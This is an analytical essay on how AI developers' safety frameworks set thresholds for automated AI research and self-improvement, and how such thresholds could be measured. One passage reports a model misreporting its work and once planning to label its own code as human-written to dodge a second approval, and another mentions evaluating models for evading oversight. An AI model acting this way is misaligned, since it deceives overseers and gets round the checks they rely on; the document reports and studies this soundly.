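In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of December 2023, OpenAI originally treated self-improvement as part of a broader category called Model Autonomy, which also covered a model's ability to copy itself and gather resources. The category had four levels, from Low to Critical. A model reached High if it could carry out open-ended machine learning tasks, on a production codebase, that would be a significant step towards improving itself. One way to reach Critical was to conduct AI research fully autonomously, for example by finding and confirming a twofold gain in compute efficiency.

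Both levels described things the model could do alone, without comparing it with a human researcher or a past rate of progress. A twofold efficiency gain is much easier to check than a "superhuman" scientist, although one lucky discovery would not show that the model could keep making them. In 2025, OpenAI separated self-improvement from the rest because it saw a distinct danger in a "hard-to-track rapid acceleration in AI capabilities". It also removed the Low and Medium levels, which it said had played no part in its work.

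The 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework still applied in November 2026, when OpenAI rated the GPT-6.2 models against it. In August, OpenAI had said it would "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards during training as well as deployment. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* described this as a rewrite already under way. The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 did not replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) calls "the foundation" of its approach in that document.

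OpenAI has gone further in public statements than in its framework. In September 2026 it wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today" and should wait until it can be done safely, as Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reported. It added that the decision to proceed should depend on "informed democratic choices" as well as on whether people can keep control, whereas the framework leaves that decision to the company.

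The same proposal called for international technical standards, which, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026), would include shared measurements of progress towards recursive self-improvement and rules on human oversight that trigger an immediate review. OpenAI does not want the standards to become a licensing system or a compulsory check before release. Its request for shared measurements implies that none exists yet, although its own Critical level depends on one.

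### Would the Critical level trigger in time?

In May 2026 a critic argued that OpenAI's Critical level would trigger too late, that nobody could measure it, and that OpenAI should not be the one to decide when a model had reached it. The critic also objected to a clause that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor has weaker ones.

The objection about timing is strongest against the lagging indicator. If "several months" means six, a company would have made the equivalent of two and a half years of progress at the 2024 rate before the indicator triggered. A smaller acceleration might never trigger it, since a company could work at four times the 2024 pace for a year, making the equivalent of four years of progress, and still not meet the condition.

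OpenAI has two partial answers. The leading indicator could trigger first, and the framework calls for extra safeguards both on models that have reached Critical and on models that OpenAI forecasts will reach it. The critic dismisses the leading indicator because a model that outperforms the best human scientists already exists by the time it triggers. The dismissal seems hasty, since one such agent would still need time and large amounts of compute to change the pace of the whole field. But the warning could be short, because if each copy of the agent needed little compute, the company could start thousands of them on chips it already had.

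A threshold that halts development also needs to be higher than one that only requires a report, because a mistaken halt does more harm than an unnecessary report. This is a reason to place Critical well above Anthropic's twofold test, but it does not explain why the High level, the only earlier warning in the category, leads to so few measures beyond security.

### Can anyone measure it?

OpenAI does not define a generation, but it gives the step from o1 to o3 as an example. It previewed o1 in September 2024, released the full version in December, announced o3 later that month and released o3 in April 2025. Depending on the dates used, the step took about 14, 19 or 31 weeks, and a fifth of that is about three, four or six weeks. Whether a later pair of models meets the threshold could therefore depend on which dates are used, and a company can also affect the result by choosing when to release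 a model.

Measuring capabilities would avoid the problem of release dates but introduce statistical error. Epoch AI has estimated that better algorithms halve the compute needed to train a model to a given standard every 4.5 to 14.3 months (95% range). The critic concluded that a fivefold acceleration might already lie within this uncertainty.

The range around the eight-month estimate extends by a factor of about 1.8 either way. If a later estimate had an independent error of the same size, the ratio between the two rates would be uncertain by a factor of about 2.3 either way. If OpenAI then measured a fivefold acceleration, the true figure could be between 2.2 and 11. OpenAI could be confident that progress had sped up, but could not tell whether it had crossed the fivefold threshold.

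A twofold threshold would do worse on the same data, because its range would run from about 0.9 to 4.5, which includes the possibility of no acceleration. The critic's demands for an earlier threshold and a more measurable one therefore conflict, at least while the measurements are this rough. Progress made after the main training run is even harder to measure, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than this calculation assumes.

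The objection is stronger for the "superhuman research-scientist agent". OpenAI does not specify whether such an agent must outperform the average scientist or the best one, or which parts of the job it must do better. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate entries for tests for Critical capabilities in biology and in cybersecurity. For self-improvement, it lists tests for High and "additional informational assessments", but no tests for Critical.

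### Who decides, and what happens if a competitor moves first

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, reviews the test results and recommends whether to treat a model as High or Critical. It may rely on "holistic judgment" as well as scores. The company's leadership can accept or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI brings in outside evaluators, if they are available, when it thinks a release warrants deeper testing.

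Outside groups tested GPT-5.5's abilities in biology and cybersecurity, but none tested it for self-improvement, which supports the critic's complaint. Testing the finished product would not be enough, though. Much of the evidence lies in how fast the company's research is going and what its unreleased models can do, so an outside check would need unusual access.

The competitor clause is narrower than the critic's term "escape hatch" suggests. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. OpenAI could find it hard to confirm a competitor's self-improvement capability, because the competitor might keep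 its best research model to itself. But OpenAI itself judges whether the conditions are met, and remaining more protective than the other developer is a weak guarantee if that developer is reckless.

### A halt at a two-month time horizon

The critic proposed replacing the Critical level with a single threshold, a time horizon of two months as estimated by METR. Development would halt once an independent body decided that the estimate for a model had passed two months. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes with a stated probability, here 50%. The critic chose two months because a good researcher needs roughly that long, without AI, to write a paper that a leading machine learning conference accepts.

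A two-month limit on the horizon has clear advantages over OpenAI's wording. People outside the company could see the limit approaching, and the company could not change it without their noticing. The horizon can also pass two months before research accelerates, so the halt could come early enough to be useful. The critic concedes that the exact figure is arbitrary but thinks it matters more to have one.

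However, the figure is imprecise, because "two months" could mean about 350 hours of work, at forty hours a week, or all of the hours in two calendar months, which is about 1,460, or about four times as many. If horizons double every three and a half months, as the critic assumed, the choice moves the halt by about seven months. A binding rule would have to specify which measure applies.

A more serious weakness is that completing long, well-specified tasks is different from being able to replace a research group. If a model could complete two-month programming projects half the time but still chose poor experiments, the halt would come too early. The halt could also come too late, because thousands of agents, each good at tasks that take a day, might transform a laboratory if people divided up the work well. The comparison with a conference paper hides this difference, because much of a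 researcher's two months goes into deciding what to study.

Testing at this length would also be slow and expensive. Timing three people on each of twenty two-month tasks would take ten person-years of skilled labour. Testers would be tempted to extrapolate from shorter tasks, which would weaken the proposal's main advantage, that everyone can check the limit. The competitive problem would also remain, because an independent measurement would show that OpenAI had reached the limit but would not stop other companies from passing it.

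The independent judge is the stronger part of the proposal and would work with other thresholds too. The two-month horizon makes more sense as a trigger for a compulsory outside review than for a halt, because a review would be less disruptive if the alarm proved false. The reviewers could examine the company's own research records.

### Google DeepMind's acceleration and automation levels

Google DeepMind has published four versions of its *Frontier Safety Framework* since May 2024. The current one, version 3.1, dates from 17 April 2026. Its main thresholds are "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further safeguards. Two of them concern AI R&D, which Google DeepMind calls machine learning R&D.

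A model reaches Google DeepMind's acceleration level if people have used it to speed up AI development and, as a result, AI progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Version 2.0 gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example of substantial acceleration (Google DeepMind, 2025), but the current version gives neither a number nor a period. The test is stricter than Anthropic's on timing and cause, because the acceleration must already have happened and the model must have caused it. Anthropic can rely on a forecast, and the model need only be a plausible cause.

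A model reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of "any team of researchers at Google" whose job is to improve AI capabilities, at "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs". "Any" is ambiguous. It most naturally means that the model could replace whichever team one picked, which comes close to replacing them all, but it could also mean that replacing one small team is enough. The cost limit is tighter than Anthropic's factor of five, but Google DeepMind does not specify whether the costs include compute for experiments.

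Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" below each of these levels to warn that a model might reach the level before the next full assessment. The threshold can draw on test scores, expert opinion and other evidence. When a model reaches it, Google DeepMind assesses how close the model is to the level and draws up a response plan. If the model is still far away and the risk is acceptable, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. This makes sense when a test turns out to be too easy, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether the threshold was changed for that reason or because the change suited the company. The framework gives no figures for the alert thresholds.

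Google DeepMind may also use information about how much AI has sped up its own research. It does not expect anyone to put significantly more effort than Google into using models for AI research, so its own experience is a reasonable guide. Tests for misuse have to allow for greater effort, because criminals might work harder than the company to get dangerous biological information out of a model.

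Version 3.1 also introduced "Tracked Capability Levels", which cover less severe risks and carry lighter requirements. The level in this area concerns stealth and situational awareness, meaning whether a model understands its surroundings and can evade basic oversight well enough to undermine human control. A model could do much of a researcher's job without reaching this level, because it is not an earlier stage of research ability.

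The two research levels call for different degrees of security, on the same RAND scale that Anthropic uses:

- For acceleration, Google DeepMind recommends level 3. This may include measures to stop one person from getting at the weights alone and to prevent data from leaving the company. It expects the acceleration to come from models combined with the company's own tools and working methods, so stolen weights would be worth less by themselves.
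- For automation, it recommends level 4, which may add isolation of the weights and better protected data centres.

A model at either level also needs a safety case before external release or "high-risk" internal deployment. Using an automated research team on Google's next model would presumably count as high-risk. Further development does not require these deployment safeguards, so Google could keep training the model without them.

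The security levels are recommendations too. Google DeepMind may accept weaker security if it matches what other developers apply to similar models, or if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks. This is looser than OpenAI's competitor clause, which requires OpenAI to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other company's. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the update, calls the update an improvement overall but finds the new governance section thin and external accountability limited. That section describes legal, compliance and safety reviews in general terms and does not name the people or committee who decide.

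### Other developers

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve developers with published policies when version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy was current. They included Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, but no company from mainland China.

Amazon's framework of February 2025 has the clearest threshold for AI R&D among these four. It describes a model that could replace human researchers and fully automate the research, development and deployment of frontier models that pose severe risks. Amazon does not specify which researchers the model would replace, at what cost or how fast. It committed to deploying a model beyond the threshold only with appropriate safeguards.

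Microsoft's framework, from the same month, tracks "advanced autonomy", the ability to complete expert-level tasks without help, and includes AI R&D among those tasks. The category is broader than research, so a model could score highly by being good at other long tasks.

Meta's February 2025 framework covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons but has no threshold for AI R&D. OpenAI credits Meta's framework as one influence on its criteria for choosing which dangers to track, but decided that self-improvement met those criteria. xAI's August 2025 framework covers misuse and loss of control but also has no threshold for automated research.

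DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot had published no comparable frameworks by the end of 2025. The nearest Chinese equivalent is a risk framework that Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, published with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025. In an accompanying assessment, the laboratory tested models for risks that included uncontrolled autonomous AI R&D.

| Developer | Wording in brief | Human comparison | Pace comparison | Consequence |
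|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Substitution or acceleration | Its entire research staff | Twofold | Risk reporting, no automatic halt |
| OpenAI, High | Impact of an assistant for every researcher | A strong mid-career research engineer | None | High-standard security and a misalignment safeguards report |
| OpenAI, Critical | Fully automated AI R&D | A "superhuman" research scientist | A generation in a fifth of the 2024 time, for several months | Halt until OpenAI specifies Critical safeguards |
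| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI use has substantially sped up AI progress | None | Historical rates, no multiple given | Security level 3 recommended, safety case |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Full automation of a team's work | Any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at similar cost | None | Security level 4 recommended, safety case |
| Amazon (2025) | Full automation of frontier model development | Human researchers, unspecified | None | No deployment without safeguards |
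| Microsoft (2025) | Autonomous expert-level tasks, including AI R&D | Experts | None | Stronger safeguards |
| Meta and xAI (2025) | No AI R&D threshold | None | None | None specific to AI R&D |

The same laboratory could meet some of these thresholds and not others. In one hypothetical laboratory, AI does all the engineering, people still choose the experiments, and progress runs at three times its earlier rate and seems likely to accelerate further. This laboratory would meet Anthropic's acceleration test and probably Google DeepMind's, and its models would almost certainly be at OpenAI's High level. They would not reach OpenAI's Critical level, Google DeepMind's automation level or Amazon's threshold. Meta's and xAI's 2025 frameworks had no AI R&D threshold.

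## Why human researchers are the yardstick, and which researchers

Developers compare their models with people who range from a new employee to a company's entire research staff. These comparisons differ more in who decides what to work on than in technical difficulty. Anthropic describes how this responsibility grows over a career at the company. New staff carry out tasks that someone else has specified, such as fixing a broken export button. More experienced people receive a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under load, and design the approach themselves. The most senior decide which problems the team should work on.

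### From a new employee to an entire staff

Until February 2026, Anthropic used the lowest point of comparison, an entry-level, remote-only researcher. To replace this person, a model would have to take on a task from a colleague, work on it for days or weeks, and return a result that others could rely on. "Remote-only" presumably excludes work that must be done in person. The model could still be very bad at choosing research directions, since new employees aren't expected to do that.

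By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had beaten the best human results on nearly all of Anthropic's automated research tasks. Yet of the 18 staff who answered a survey about the model, only one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months' work on its scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and manages its steps. Its reported weaknesses included managing a vague task for a week, understanding the organisation's priorities and checking its own work. Anthropic suspected that these estimates were too high, because respondents had lowered their estimates for the previous model after discussing the question with the company.

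OpenAI's High level refers to a more experienced person, a mid-career research engineer who assists each researcher. A model that gave this much help would probably need to work out how to reach a goal, but the researcher could still choose the goal. Because OpenAI compares the benefit to researchers, the model's strengths can make up for its weaknesses. A model that writes a day's worth of code in a minute but needs checking every hour might help as much as a good engineer. It could therefore reach this level before it could fully replace a new employee, so the comparisons do not form a strict order.

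None of the main frameworks uses a very good or senior researcher as its official threshold, but Anthropic has used one in practice. When it assessed Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 in 2026, it concluded each time that the model was not close to substituting for its researchers and engineers, "especially relatively senior ones". A model at a senior researcher's level would have to decide which problems deserve a team's time, recognise a dead end and know which results to trust. It could still be worse than the best person in a given specialism, and a laboratory needs many specialisms.

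The "superhuman" scientist in OpenAI's Critical level would have to do research better than people do. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the forecast *AI 2027*, uses a similar milestone called the Superhuman AI Researcher. As thezvi explains, this system could take over AI research but not necessarily other work, and the group has a separate milestone for AI that could automate all white-collar jobs. A superhuman researcher might be bad at negotiating a contract for chips, and it might be too expensive to run in large numbers.

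Anthropic's substitution test covers its entire staff of research scientists and engineers. To pass, its models would have to cost no more than the limit, match the best person in every specialism, and work together as well as the staff do, including dividing up work and catching one another's mistakes. They would not have to be superhuman at anything, or be able to run the company or keep it secure.

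### The case for measuring against people

Developers use human researchers as the yardstick mainly because the supply of skilled people is one of the limits on the pace of AI research, and they worry about what happens if AI removes that limit. Such people are scarce enough that Meta reportedly offered signing bonuses of $100 million to lure key researchers from rivals, according to Transformer. Anthropic reasons the same way about biology. Its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons is AI that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to making them. Anthropic suggests the relevant specialists number in the hundreds.

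A second possible reason, which developers rarely give, is that research ability has no agreed absolute scale. Anthropic does combine many benchmark scores into one number, the AECI (its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index). It sets Claude Sonnet 3.5's score at 130, and on that scale Mythos 5.1 scored about 162. Readers can tell from these scores that the newer model is stronger, but not whether either model could run a research project. The claim that a model can do a senior researcher's job is much vaguer than a score of 162, but governments and the public can learn far more from it about what has changed.

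Staff can also judge the comparison well because they know what they would expect of a colleague. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic used Claude to search 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version for problems, including mistakes that "a competent employee wouldn't make". In 41 cases, the model had stated an unverified guess as fact. In 16, it had reported work as done or checked when it was not. It once planned to record its own code as a human's work so that the change would need one approval instead of two, but a permission check stopped it. A benchmark that scored only the finished code could miss these problems.

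However, Anthropic gives no human baseline for the counts, such as how often its engineers say they have tested something when they haven't, which presumably happens sometimes. The examples are good evidence of how the model's failures differ from what colleagues expect, but they cannot show how far its overall reliability falls below a person's.

Relying on staff judgement also makes the conclusion hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer made a qualitative judgement that Mythos Preview was not close to replacing researchers, based on conversations with employees and observations of their work. Anthropic called the judgement informed but admitted that it was "inherently difficult to make its basis legible". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February 2026 assessment had relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. These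 staff knew the work better than any outsider could, but they were judging their employer's product.

Another advantage of comparing models with people is that the comparison does not depend on any single benchmark. When models saturated Anthropic's automated research tasks, the company could still ask its staff whether a model could do their jobs. It did not run the automated tasks on Mythos 5.1.

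### Why very good researchers

The best-known argument for a high standard comes from the commentator Tom Davidson of the non-profit Forethought Research. In 2025, he told Transformer that the top researchers behind the biggest innovations in AI might number only in the "double digits". If so, the field cannot easily get more of the people who matter most, because they are rare and take years to train. But a company that built a system as good as these researchers could run thousands or millions of copies.

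The view that a few people drive the biggest innovations implies that improving a system from ordinary to excellent matters far more than improving it from useless to ordinary. If there are fifty such people and a company runs 5,000 copies of a system at their level, the supply of top researchers grows about a hundredfold. If the system were only as good as a new employee, the copies would still add a lot of labour, but the same fifty people would have to decide what all of them should try.

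Davidson's "double digits" is an informal estimate and hard to test. Top researchers may produce the biggest innovations partly because their employers give them the most compute and the best colleagues, and copying such a researcher would not add any compute.

Copies of one model may also be too similar. When experts tested Mythos 5.1 on biology, Anthropic found that it "tended to converge on the same design regardless of how it was prompted". If that also happens in AI research, a thousand copies may contribute far less than a thousand people who disagree about what to try. The copies would still be useful for testing ideas, and a company could make them more varied by changing their instructions, training or information.

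The Mythos Preview system card gives Anthropic's own reason for concentrating on senior staff. Anthropic argued that a great deal of talent and compute already goes into improving models, so a dramatic acceleration would require AI that could either fill at least many senior research roles or bring an extreme specialised ability to an area at the core of AI research. Anthropic expected to notice such a specialised ability easily, so it considered it unlikely "by default" that a model could dramatically accelerate research without being able to replace most of the researchers.

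Two months later, Anthropic made an argument that suggests a lower standard. Critics had said that choosing problems is the most important part of research, so an AI that cannot do it remains only an assistant. Anthropic replied that ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, it said, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude does this work well. Anthropic argued that even if Claude never developed good research taste, progress would still accelerate because each person could direct far more work than before.

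These arguments conflict over where the threshold belongs. If senior judgement is the main constraint, AI has to match senior researchers before the danger becomes serious. If most progress comes from routine work, progress could accelerate dangerously while those researchers are still irreplaceable. Davidson's few dozen people might well be essential to the next advance like the Transformer, but not to making two years of ordinary progress in one year. A threshold meant to detect a doubling of the pace also needs to cover AI that doubles it without replacing them.

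### Acceleration without replacement

Events in 2026 support the argument for a lower standard. METR spent 11 weeks studying AI research at Anthropic and reported in November that the company's models had been improving nearly twice as fast since October 2025 as before. METR thought AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, although it considered its estimate of the share uncertain. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training without human help. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that much of the acceleration came from people using models as research assistants.

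In April, Anthropic considered two ways a model could dramatically accelerate research, by broadly replacing senior staff or through extreme specialised skill. METR's findings suggest a model could also do this by helping with almost everything, even if it cannot take over the senior jobs. A human yardstick based on replacement would not measure this kind of acceleration.

Developers can reply that they do not rely on a replacement test alone. Anthropic has a separate acceleration test, and OpenAI's High level measures how much a model helps researchers who remain in their jobs. This is a good defence of the frameworks as a whole, but developers who make it concede that comparing a model with a particular kind of employee cannot detect every dangerous form of automation, however well they choose the employee.

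### Individuals and teams

A model that can replace any one researcher may still be unable to replace all of them at once. Researchers on a team check each other's claims, remember why earlier projects failed, and argue about what to do next. If a laboratory replaced one researcher with a model, the remaining staff would catch many of the model's mistakes, but if it replaced everyone, other models would have to catch them.

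One failure that Anthropic published shows why this is difficult. While Mythos 5 was helping to investigate a faulty software release, another AI agent wrongly linked an alert to the release. Mythos 5 passed the claim on without noticing that the alert had gone off before the release. When the human user questioned the claim, the model admitted that this was the third time in the review that the user's doubts had caught a real problem. A team made up only of such models would have needed a member that questioned claims as this user did.

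Teams can also be easier to replace than individuals, because no single model has to do everything. One model could write fast code for chips, another could look for errors in data, and a third could review the results. A company can also have several agents repeat the same work and compare their answers, which would be wasteful with human staff. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude starts building its own successor as AI safety debate intensifies* (2026) reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic in August. The ability of so many agents to organise themselves is partly separate from research skill, and a survey about replacing one junior colleague would provide little evidence of it.

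### A standard that moves

The human side of the comparison is also changing. METR used to measure AI's effect on software developers' productivity by randomly choosing which of their tasks they could use AI for. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, explains that this has become impractical because many developers now refuse to do tasks without AI, even for a study. Developers also work differently when they use AI, so the time they spend on a task has become a poor measure of productivity.

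A developer therefore has to decide whether a "researcher" means a person with AI tools or without them. If the person has the tools, the model alone must match the person and the model working together, which is possible only when the person adds almost nothing. If the person works without the tools, fewer and fewer people can show what such a researcher achieves.

OpenAI avoids much of this problem by tying its High level to what its researchers could do in 2024. Anthropic similarly suggests, for biology, imagining a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. But its substitution test for AI R&D has no such date and refers only to Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, who now do most of their work with Claude.

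A moving standard is defensible for the substitution test. If removing the staff would still slow the laboratory down, they are doing something the models cannot, even if their job has changed since 2024. It is much worse for measuring uplift, because staff who have forgotten how slow the old way was cannot reliably say how much faster they work now.

Another option is to count work instead of people, which avoids having to define a typical researcher. By Anthropic's own count, Claude "led" 26% of the company's model R&D in August, up from none in February. "Led" means the model could complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. But the total amount of work also changes, because AI takes on jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes to reduce one class of errors, and the supervising engineer estimated that this would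 have taken a person four years. Counting such work as automated research would raise Claude's share even though it replaced nothing that people used to do.

### What "equivalent" means at a different cost and speed

"Equivalent to a researcher" could refer to the quality of a finished project, the work done in an hour or the work done for a dollar. The phrase is ambiguous because a model's output depends on how many copies the company runs and for how long, while a person works at roughly one speed and at a known cost.

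In one experiment, Anthropic gave Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. If the researchers worked 80 hours between them, the agents needed ten times as many hours. If each researcher cost the company $500,000 a year, their week cost about $19,000, nearly the same as the agents' compute.

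The agents clearly achieved a better final result and more per dollar. The comparison per hour of work is less clear, because nobody knows what the human researchers would have achieved with another 720 hours. The number of hours matters little to a company that can run many agents at once. However, people chose the problem and decided how to score it, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

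Anthropic's fivefold cost limit deals with only part of this. A system that does a senior researcher's work at twenty times the cost but in a tenth of the time fails the substitution test, yet a rich company in a close race might still pay for it during the few months that mattered most. The definition would need a separate criterion for speed, and none of the developers' human comparisons has one. OpenAI's Critical level and Anthropic's acceleration test do include speed, but they measure how fast AI progresses instead of how fast the replacement works.

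### Too low or too high

A low standard is useful for ruling out danger, because a model that cannot do a new employee's job almost certainly cannot replace the whole staff. According to METR, Anthropic reasoned this way in February 2026 when it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of automating any R&D because it could not easily automate entry-level jobs. The argument is strong against full automation but weaker against acceleration, since a model that cannot do an entry-level job could still make every existing researcher much faster.

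When a model meets a low standard, such as the level of a new employee, that does not show that anything dangerous has happened, so a company will be reluctant to attach expensive safeguards to it. Anthropic dropped its entry-level threshold two weeks after writing that it was finding it increasingly hard to rule out that a model had reached it.

A high standard, by contrast, risks triggering safeguards too late. If a company's models can replace its entire research staff, almost anyone would agree that strong safeguards are necessary, but by then the company may have been using those models to speed up its research for a year or more. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic wrote that it wanted its threshold to trigger early in a feedback loop, before progress became extremely fast. The substitution test alone is badly suited to that purpose. Several standards with increasingly demanding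 safeguards would suit it better, though they would lead to more arguments about whether a model had met each one.

### One system against every comparison

A system could write code and run experiments better than any person but be poor at choosing questions. If told to cut the compute needed for a training run by 20%, it might find a way overnight. But if asked to make the next model better at mathematics, without being told how, it might run 200 flawless experiments on variations of what the team has already tried and miss the idea a good researcher would have started with.

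A milder version of this pattern already exists. METR tested Mythos 5.1 before its release and found it especially strong where success was easy to measure and feedback was plentiful. In findings that Anthropic published, METR judged the model below expert level in research judgement and probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks.

| Comparison | Does the imagined system match it? | Why |
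|---|---|---|
| Entry-level remote researcher | Probably | Other people choose the questions, though the system may struggle if its tasks are vague |
| Mid-career engineer assisting every researcher | Yes | It gives researchers more help than an engineer could, and they supply the questions |
| Very good or senior researcher | No | Choosing questions is a large part of the job |
| Superhuman scientist | Probably not | It is superhuman at only some parts of research, though the definition may allow an exception |
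| Entire research staff | No | Someone still has to choose the questions |

The superhuman scientist is a possible exception. The imagined system might make more discoveries in a year than any human scientist just by trying more things, and that could meet OpenAI's loose definition.

With this system, a laboratory that once needed 1,000 researchers might need only 50, but the system would still fail Anthropic's substitution test. How fast the laboratory progressed would depend largely on how much compute each experiment needed. If experiments needed little, the system could make up for its poor judgement by testing nearly every idea. If each one occupied thousands of chips for a week, the 50 researchers' choices of what to test would matter enormously, and the laboratory might not progress much faster than before.

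### OpenAI's research intern and automated researcher

OpenAI also uses human roles to describe what it hopes to build. In October 2025, chief executive Sam Altman said it was plausible that OpenAI would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028 (quoted in TechRadar, *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*). On 6 September 2026, the company announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the intern milestone.

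The title "intern" describes the system's place in the organisation better than its skill. Many human interns could not manage its longest tasks, but it still depends on people for direction. In the six months before the announcement, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. OpenAI published rising success rates but no pass mark, so outsiders cannot tell how reliable the system had to be to count as an intern.

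OpenAI also reported that its agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in its research organisation. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure shows only how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers those agents could replace.

OpenAI wants the automated researcher to advance deep learning and alignment under human supervision. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. The imagined system that is weak at choosing questions would therefore count as an extraordinary intern, but not as a researcher. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the main challenge was reaching automated research in a way that "keeps people a part of the continued improvement process", rather than reaching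 it at all.

Neither milestone is a threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, so reaching one does not alone require new safeguards. A "legitimate" researcher might be no better than an average member of OpenAI's research staff, and so would not meet the Critical level's description of a "superhuman" scientist. Thousands of copies might still fully automate the company's research, which OpenAI's definition of Critical also covers. OpenAI would then have to assess the copies together, although its goal refers to a single researcher.

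## From researchers' productivity to the pace of AI progress

A large gain in researchers' productivity can produce a much smaller gain in the pace of AI progress. The size of the difference depends mainly on how well labour can make up for scarce compute and how quickly good ideas get harder to find.

### Why double the rate means an 81-fold scale-up

To explain what double the rate of progress means, Anthropic starts with a year in which training compute and algorithmic efficiency (the capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute) each triple, giving a 3 × 3 = 9-fold effective scale-up. Two such years give a 9 × 9 = 81-fold scale-up, which a company moving at double the rate needs to achieve in one year.

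Doubling the pace of progress requires squaring the scale-up in effective compute, because capability scores rise roughly with its logarithm. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that implies about seven extra points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for each tripling. At that rate, a 9-fold scale-up adds about 14 points and an 81-fold one about 29. Doubling the scale-up to 18-fold would add only about 19 points, making progress a third faster.

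AI that does research can improve algorithms fairly directly, but it can't quickly supply more chips or power stations. If compute still grows 3-fold, algorithmic efficiency has to grow 81 ÷ 3 = 27-fold. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, the company must fit three years of algorithmic progress into one to double the overall rate of progress, measured on a logarithmic scale.

Algorithmic progress would need to speed up less if algorithms accounted for more of AI progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one third to larger training runs. On that split, algorithmic progress has to run 2.5 times as fast to double the overall pace.

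### The work that does not get faster

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, gives the effect of speeding up only part of a job. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, then for the whole job:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose AI makes 80% of a laboratory's work 12 times faster. In a project that used to take 100 days, 80 days of work now take 6.7 days. The other 20 days are unchanged, so the project takes 26.7 days and is finished 3.75 times as fast. Even if the 80% took no time, the other 20 days would limit the speed-up to 5 times.

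This limit assumes that no task can make up for another. In practice, a laboratory that can code quickly can try ten variants of an idea instead of thinking hard about which one to try. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models research as a large set of tasks that can partly make up for one another. With 80% of tasks automated and unlimited AI labour, the formula gives a ceiling of 5 if tasks cannot replace each other at all, as in Amdahl's law. At the degree of substitution that Tadepalli takes as a baseline, the ceiling is about 62. Actual gains would be lower because no laboratory has unlimited AI labour, but the limit depends on how far tasks can replace each other as well as on the share of work that AI can do.

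Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied similar reasoning to Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that researchers had spent half their time coding before AI. If each piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work to be useful, and that other work got no faster, researchers who handed all their coding to AI could at most double their output of useful code, so they would have had no reason to produce eight times as much.

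A formula that allows some substitution between coding and other work puts a researcher's output at about 2.8 times its former level, the square root of eight. The result stays within 3% of that figure across a wide range of assumptions about substitution. If coding is a poor substitute for other work, researchers must have moved time from coding to their other tasks, so AI must have sped up coding well over eightfold for them to produce eight times the code.

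The eightfold rise in code may overstate the rise in useful work, because AI may write more lines to do the same thing, or researchers may ask for tools they barely need. If the new code uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same task, a rough figure from an earlier METR experiment, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4-fold. With that smaller rise, researchers' output increases only 1.8- to 2.1-fold in a version of the model where AI helps less with high-stakes code. Kwa's central estimate was 2.5-fold, and others at METR disagreed with the assumptions and the conclusion.

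### Labour and experiment compute

A more productive researcher still needs chips to test ideas on. A production function, which relates the inputs of a process to its output, can include both:

research output = labour^a × experiment compute^(1 − a)

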